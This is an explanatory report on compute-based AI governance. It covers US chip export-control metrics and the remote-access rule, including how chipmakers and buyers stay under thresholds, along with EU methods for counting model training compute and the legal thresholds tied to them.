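Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if the product of its speed and bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS included link speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. But a chip had to meet both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by changing only one. Nvidia reduced the link speed, announcing the A800, a version of its A100, within weeks and the H800, a version of the H100, in early 2023.

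| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The A800 lost a third of its link speed and the H800 more than half, but both kept their full processing speed for AI. The H800 also lost nearly all its 64-bit speed, which fell to about 1 trillion operations per second. With the APP weight for non-vector processors, one of the fastest AI chips in the world therefore rates 0.3 WT, less than half the 2006 limit.

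Slower links were a handicap, but engineers could reduce it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data crossed the slower links. The A800 and H800 are clear cases of actual gaming, because Nvidia reported true specifications and broke no rule, yet its customers kept most of the capability that the limit was supposed to deny them.

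In October 2023, BIS replaced link speed in the test with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS also added a "gray zone" of somewhat weaker chips, which exporters had to notify it about before selling. That zone covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The A800 and H800 both had a TPP of at least 4,800, so they now needed a licence.

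The density test was meant to stop manufacturers from evading the TPP limit by dividing a powerful design into several small chips, each with a low rating, for the buyer to recombine. Small chips that do a lot of work per square millimetre fail the test. A chip passes only if it is fairly slow and uses silicon inefficiently, which makes each unit of computing power more expensive.

Nvidia's next product, the H20, met both conditions narrowly. It uses the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing capacity switched off. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below the gray-zone limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2. A chip with the same performance and half the silicon would have had a density of 5.8, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. Gaming cards faced only the 4,800 TPP limit, and Nvidia similarly reduced the TPP of its RTX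 4090 gaming card from about 5,285 to about 4,707 for the Chinese version.

Nvidia cut far more from the H20 than from its predecessors. At 16 bits, the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's calculation speed, so a company would need nearly seven to match one H100. For training, the 2023 rule therefore achieved much of what BIS intended. But the H20 has the same link speed as the H100, 900 GB/s, and its memory is larger and faster. This matters for inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly to produce an answer, and memory speed often determines how quickly the answer appears. Where memory speed is the only constraint, an H20 would be about 19 per cent faster than an H100. The H20 therefore fits the purpose of a rule meant to limit training but largely defeats one meant to limit running models, so whether it counts as gaming depends on the rule's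 aim.

Hardware controls concentrated on processors for two years. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes a December 2024 rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China and Macau. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, including Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with better memory. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment.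 AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just below the new limit. The chip came before the limit, so officials probably chose a number that would admit it, rather than AMD designing the chip to fit the rule.

### From single chips to national totals

A limit on each chip's performance doesn't restrict how many chips somebody buys. Seven H20s can match one H100, at least in arithmetic throughput, just as a cluster of desktop computers could once substitute for a supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to assess buyers and data centres as well as chips. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created advance approval for data centres in certain countries, so that trusted operators could import chips without a licence for each order.

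The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added up TPP across whole countries. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but exempted 18 close allies and partners. Most other countries received an allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that any single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. It also reports that large operators from the United States and allied countries could get one approval for data centres around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

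BIS had to receive the recipient's certificate before any shipment above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The recipient promised not to transfer chips or rent out access to them outside the favoured countries.

Small orders did not count towards a country's allocation. Thirty separate buyers could each have imported 26.9 million TPP in a year, for a total of 807 million, more than the country's three-year allocation. An obvious way to exploit this would have been to split orders among newly formed companies. We don't know how often this would have happened, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of the rule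 still mattered.

### Counting the computing power a data centre rents out

Chinese companies found it simpler to rent time on chips in other countries, where the owners had bought them legally, than to import chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The National Law Review links their purchases to Chinese demand for rented capacity, though it suspects that some of the chips also went on to China.

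The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a limit based on aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

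An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies to the capacity these companies can use, whatever the data centre's total size, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without passing the limit.

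The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. In newer Nvidia chips, it is equivalent to 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia sells B200s in racks of 72, so five racks are enough to reach it. A fixed TPP limit therefore corresponds to fewer chips with each generation, as the MTOPS limits did.

The new limit of 12,000,000 TPP is strict by several comparisons. It equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A company that rented exactly that much and achieved 40 per cent utilisation would need about 386 days to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, though 8-bit training could cut that time by about half. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. The old US reporting rule for clusters began at 10^20 FLOP/s, more than 130 times the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI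 Chips* (2026) points out that the limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let one buyer import each year without a licence.

But TPP measures a rate, and the limit, as the law firms describe it, doesn't account for how long the chips are rented. If one customer rents 750 H100s for a year and another rents 1,500 for a month, the first gets six times as much computing, but only the second exceeds the limit.

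### Linked sites, parent companies and other ways around

Operators could try to stay below the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's capacity between two sites. The rule therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are sites with physical or digital connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This addresses the clustering problem that made MTOPS ineffective, at least where the operator links the sites.

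An operator can still respond by separating its sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep capacity for restricted customers apart from the rest. A customer might also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because training needs fast connections. It could still answer users' questions, test ideas on smaller models or generate synthetic data at each site, since those jobs can run separately. The linked-site test therefore limits large training runs better than it limits total computing power. These responses are hypothetical, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured them.

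A Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule is based on the customer's ultimate parent. It also covers customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a restricted company, help train them or provide models to it. Exporters must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including how it checks who owns or controls them. The reason given in the preamble, as quoted by the National Law Review, is avoidance through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

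Someone could also install chips for permitted customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. WilmerHale adds that American companies operating data centres abroad are not exempt. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply when somebody in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

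The rule exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this means a tool that its owner designed and uses exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Systems that generate new text, images or software don't qualify. The supplier must report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and its own checks (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026).

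The exemption spares large online shops and video services whose recommendations pose little military risk. But it depends on how the chips are used, which is hard to observe from outside. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and their TPP doesn't change. A customer with a large recommender system has a reason to claim that its whole cluster runs recommendations, so enforcement relies on the supplier noticing how the chips are used.

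To address smuggling and resale, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries too high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Other law firms count only five new countries, probably because the 2023 rule already covered the Emirates and the new rule restores that requirement.

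Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence for the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as the first business day of the month after each transaction. The reports identify the parties and their ultimate parents, and can show BIS where large orders are going, though a report alone doesn't prove that the chips stay there.

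Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by designing their own and having a foreign factory make them. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is subject to control unless the factory can show otherwise, and the new rule gives the factory fewer ways to show this when BIS has not approved the designer. The largest remaining gap is the use of chips inside the United States, because the data-centre limit applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. On the National Law Review's reading of the rule, a Chinese company could rent more than 758 H100s in the United States without triggering the new licence requirement.

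### Points that lawyers call unclear

The most practical uncertainty is whether a data centre operator must add together the computing power it rents to different customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from one data centre. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit of 12 million, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether the operator must combine them. If it must, the limit applies to the total a data centre rents to restricted customers. Otherwise, it applies only to each customer, and a data centre could serve any number of them. This choice matters more than a modest change in the limit would.

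The rule also treats recommender systems inconsistently. Its text exempts them, but Katten reports that, under the preamble, operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it.

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than 50 per cent of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The 50 per cent test depends on the company's share of the data centre, unlike the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, which is an absolute amount. A data centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 to a Chinese company fails the test, while one with 100,000 that rents 40,000 to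 such a company passes. An operator near 50 per cent could pass by finding more customers elsewhere, without reducing the Chinese company's access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, which Congress has not passed. That support suggests BIS thought it needed the extra power. BIS can reply that it is regulating what happens to exported hardware, which is within its traditional powers, rather than the sale of a service. This argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre, and weaker when an operator that already has the chips accepts another customer.

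Operators can't wait for a court to settle these questions. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or face future export restrictions. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, but an operator just below that limit can't be sure.

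## Counting the compute used to train one model

A chip's rating follows from its design, but a training total depends on what a developer did with thousands of chips over several months, and usually only the developer has the full record. Because there was no standard method, Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024 following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The European Commission has since published a method in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

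The annex describes two methods. One starts from the hardware, and the other starts from the model and its training data.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

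The Commission worked through an example that it calls Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters. The model's published description gave 370,000 hours of H100 use, which supplies N and L together. The Commission took the chip's 16-bit peak speed and assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent:

C = 370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23. The weakest number is the 50 per cent utilisation, because it is the only one that did not come from a record or a data sheet. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. Over that range, Model H's total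 could be between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23.

A developer can measure its own utilisation instead of assuming it. It usually counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) the system processes per second, multiplies by the operations each token requires, and divides by the peak speed of the chips. It calculates the operations per token from the model's structure, so a hardware estimate made this way uses part of the other method.

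H and U must also refer to the same number format. Suppose an H100 achieves 600 trillion operations per second in 8-bit training, which is 30 per cent of its 8-bit peak or 61 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying the 30 per cent by the 16-bit peak would give half the true total.

The hardware method captures all the work the chips did, however unusual the training technique. Its main weakness is that it can't separate work that counts from work that doesn't when the same chips did both. It also misses work done on another company's hardware, such as generating text that the developer bought from a closed model.

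### Counting from the model

The second method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a large language model of the common design called a dense transformer, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the layer's inputs affect the error, so that it can pass the error back to the layer before, and how the layer's own parameters affect the error. Each calculation takes about as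 many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four.

The Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. Model G's developer had only 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

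The formula needs correcting for several kinds of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should be the number of active parameters. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains the rest, the frozen ones take four operations per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't have to calculate how to change them. Updating 2 billion parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 44 billion operations per token instead of 60 billion. For image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, the formula greatly underestimates the compute used.

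The formula also leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the ones before it, which matters more for long texts. The error is usually small. Erben and colleagues checked it for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5 per cent of it. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

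The Commission's test for when the formula can be used appears to contain a mistake. A footnote in the annex counts a model as large enough if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Even for a text of 131,000 tokens, that would require only about 11,000 parameters, so every modern language model passes. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, instead applies the one-twelfth test to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is far above the threshold of about 670 for a text of 8,000 tokens, but not far above the threshold of about 11,000 for a text of 131,000. A developer who trains mostly on very long texts should therefore use a detailed calculation, even though the footnote would permit the formula.

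The formula badly undercounts compute when producing the training data takes more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11. Applying 6 × P × D to the training examples alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Developers of language models now use similar techniques, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the best ones.

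### What the total includes

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so one model can have two correct totals. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it counts the cumulative total.

As a general rule, the cumulative total covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what to count and what to leave out, and it expects the list to change as techniques do. Erben and colleagues proposed a different rule, which they call inclusionary by default. They would presume that a computation counts if it directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it updates those parameters itself or creates training inputs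 that depend on the model's current state.

| Computation | Counts for the Commission? | Counts for Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the final model | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Not if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | No |
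| Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers | No | Usually not |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No | No |

The Commission also leaves out recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later.

The biggest practical disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. If the generating model and the trained model both have P parameters and the samples are equally long, generating each token takes about 2P operations and training on it takes 6P. For every ten tokens the developer keeps, it uses 200P operations for generation and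 60P for training. The Commission would count all 260P. Erben and colleagues would count only the 60P if the samples were ordinary text that another model could learn from equally well.

Their reasons are practical. A developer can buy the same text or find it online, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. But they concede that the AI Act's own explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which the Commission could hardly ignore. Despite its name, their rule counts less compute than the Commission's on this point. AlphaGo Zero's search would count under both rules, because its games were useful mainly for training the version of the system that played them.

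Distillation shows the limits of both approaches. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a large parent model, then 2 × 10^24 training a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model's total leaves out the parent's 5 × 10^25, though much of the smaller model's ability came from that compute. If the parent generated private training text, the Commission's rule on synthetic data would add the compute used to generate it, but not the compute used to train the parent. A developer can exploit this gap. The exclusion is still defensible as accounting, because one parent can be used to train many smaller models, and its full training compute would otherwise be counted again for each of them.

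The two rules also treat combined models differently. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule adds their compute together, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP. They argue that combining models rarely adds capabilities in proportion to the compute behind them. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining models, but they saw no evidence that anyone had.

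### Precision and the margin of error

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 32-bit one. The export-control rating TPP instead weights operations by their bit length. Counting them equally makes sense for a proxy for capability because, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. However, if Model H's developer had used 8-bit numbers for the same 370,000 hours at the same utilisation, the total would have doubled to 1.3 × 10^24.

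Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions and single-bit operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that for these models the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16, a figure they based on the energy each kind of operation uses. This adjustment is hard to reconcile with the principle, which they also endorse, that operations count equally, because it measures electricity instead of arithmetic.

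Developers may use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends. Since the 30 per cent applies to the reported figure, a report of 8 × 10^24 is acceptable if the true total lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. For a model that used 10^25, any report from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 is within the margin.

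The margin is fairly demanding for current practice. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published data, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer could follow either method honestly and still be off by more than 30 per cent. But a developer that believes its total is 1.04 × 10^25 and reports 8 × 10^24 isn't giving its "best judgement", even though the error is within the margin.

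### Two calculations from 2026

Engineering Group, an Italian technology company, trained its EngGPT2 model from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used the hardware method and measured utilisation separately in each phase. Pre-training took 235,000 hours on A100 chips at 21 per cent utilisation:

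C = 235,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Utilisation was lower in the later phases, falling to 14 per cent while the model was being trained to handle long texts and to 8 per cent in the next phase. These phases and the final fine-tuning were short, and the total came to 5.7 × 10^22.

The architecture method gives 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth less than the developer's figure. Mistakenly using all 16 billion parameters would give 2.4 × 10^23, which is more than four times the developer's figure and above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Ciarfaglia and colleagues classified EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model although their own total was below 10^23.

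Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, built the larger of its two Thomson models by further training Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose parameters the Chinese company Alibaba had published, for legal, tax and news work. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) calculated the compute for this further training by applying the Commission's hardware method to each stage. The longest stage, continued pre-training, used 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips for almost 12 days at an estimated 85 per cent utilisation, which came to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total for all stages was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, including about 6 per cent for running other models to score Thomson's answers during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores.

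A uniform utilisation of 30 per cent, which Chen, Parker and colleagues describe as a conservative assumption, would have given about 2.1 × 10^23. Their own figure is about 2.2 times higher. The same assumption would have been wrong in the other direction for EngGPT2:

| Utilisation | EngGPT2 (FLOP) | Thomson, larger model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own values | 5.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
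| 30 per cent throughout | 8.5 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| 50 per cent throughout | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The developers' values average about 20 per cent for EngGPT2 and 65 per cent for Thomson. No single assumed value would have brought both totals within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. A low assumption also produces a lower total, so it is conservative only from the developer's point of view.

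Thomson's own values deserve some caution too. Chen, Parker and colleagues measured utilisation while training the smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The measurements varied widely in the two stages of reinforcement learning, at 35 ± 16.5 per cent and 56 ± 19 per cent. The 85 per cent for continued pre-training is well above the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, possibly because it measures the share of time the chips were busy, which is usually higher than the share of peak speed they achieve. If the true value were 40 per cent, the total would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23. An architecture estimate could help settle this, but Chen, Parker and colleagues give the formula without a result.

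The total also leaves out the compute that Alibaba used to train the original model, which could be much more than Thomson Reuters's own. Under the Commission's rule, cumulative compute includes the training of existing parameters that a developer builds on, though the guidelines deal separately with companies that modify somebody else's model. Qwen3.5-397B has about 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the architecture method gives about 3.7 × 10^24. Adding the two stages would bring Thomson to roughly 4 × 10^24. That is still below the 10^25 threshold, as Chen, Parker and colleagues conclude, but it is about 40 per cent of it instead of 5 per cent.

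### Estimating models from outside

Most large commercial developers don't publish calculations of their training compute, and developers who report a total often don't explain how they reached it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most figures for well-known commercial models are third-party estimates. Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute. They found that, of the companies that had released reasoning models by early 2025, only DeepSeek had described its training methods and use of compute in detail.

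The best-known outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of notable models. Its staff collect what they can from papers, technical reports and other sources. They can apply the hardware method, with an assumed utilisation, if they know how many chips a developer used and for how long, or the architecture method if they know the number of parameters and training tokens.

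*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) found that, of 897 models in Epoch AI's database, 451 had a figure for training compute and only 131 had both the length of training and the number of chips. Epoch AI grades its entries by the quality of the data on compute, parameters and training data. Of the 451 models, 166 were graded confident, 77 likely and 51 speculative, and the other 157 had an unknown grade. These numbers cover many kinds of AI system over more than a decade, so they don't show how much the leading laboratories disclose today.

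To fill gaps, Morand and colleagues compared the hours of chip use that some developers reported with the hours the same training would have taken at peak speed. The comparison implied a typical utilisation of about 27 per cent. This is a reasonable value for a study of averages across hundreds of models, but a single model can be far from it, as EngGPT2 and Thomson show.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Using information in Epoch AI's database, Morand and colleagues estimate that training took 57 million A100 chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. A utilisation of 27 per cent gives 1.7 × 10^25, and utilisations from 20 to 60 per cent give 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25. If the number of hours is right, GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP at any normal utilisation, although the total remains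 uncertain by a factor of three. For a model with a central estimate near 10^25, the same uncertainty would make it unclear whether the model had crossed the legal threshold.

Outside estimates also tend to miss work done after pre-training. This mattered little when fine-tuning added only about 1 per cent to the total. But Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took up about 20 per cent of the whole budget for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. For Thomson, reinforcement learning made up about 44 per cent of the compute that Thomson Reuters itself used. Outsiders can't infer these amounts from a model's parameters and pre-training tokens, or work out how much private synthetic data its developer generated and threw away.

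## Training-compute thresholds in law, and whether they find the most capable models

Legislators have tied legal duties to the total compute used to train a model, even though outsiders, and sometimes developers, know that total only roughly. The main thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand and trigger different duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer above it must do | Status |
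|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
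| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
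| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two state laws also take a developer's revenue into account, so their heaviest duties fall on large companies. The executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a model of DNA or proteins could be dangerous at a size that is ordinary for a language model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models".

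### How the European thresholds work

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models, but its provider can contest this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification can include arguments that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by submitting a weak argument.

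The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include test results, the number of users and access to tools. For agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But nobody has to notify the Commission about a model below the threshold, so it has to find it some other way.

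The lower figure, 10^23, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. It describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the 6 × P × D formula, such a model would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. A model above 10^23 may not qualify as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a versatile model below 10^23 may qualify.

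A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Thomson Reuters's adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen model used roughly 12 per cent of the estimated original compute, well below that threshold.

The Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold, although the Act tells it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plan to update the figure. Luca Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems (European Parliament Research,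 *AI Act*, 2025). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The strongest practical argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve chips and money for a large run in advance. A regulator can't test a model until it exists, or count its users until it is released.

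A developer's estimate of training compute becomes more reliable as its preparations advance. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company planning its infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead knows roughly the most compute it could use, but not how much it will use. They suggest it becomes reasonably certain of the amount one to three weeks before the main run, after it has tested the design on smaller models and committed the chips. Because there is no trained model to examine at that point, a notification gives the regulator some warning but little evidence about risk, and the provider would find it hard to show that the model is harmless.

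Heim and Koessler add that compute is roughly proportional to cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Other measures, such as capability tests or direct estimates of risk, are closer to what the regulator cares about but harder to obtain early.

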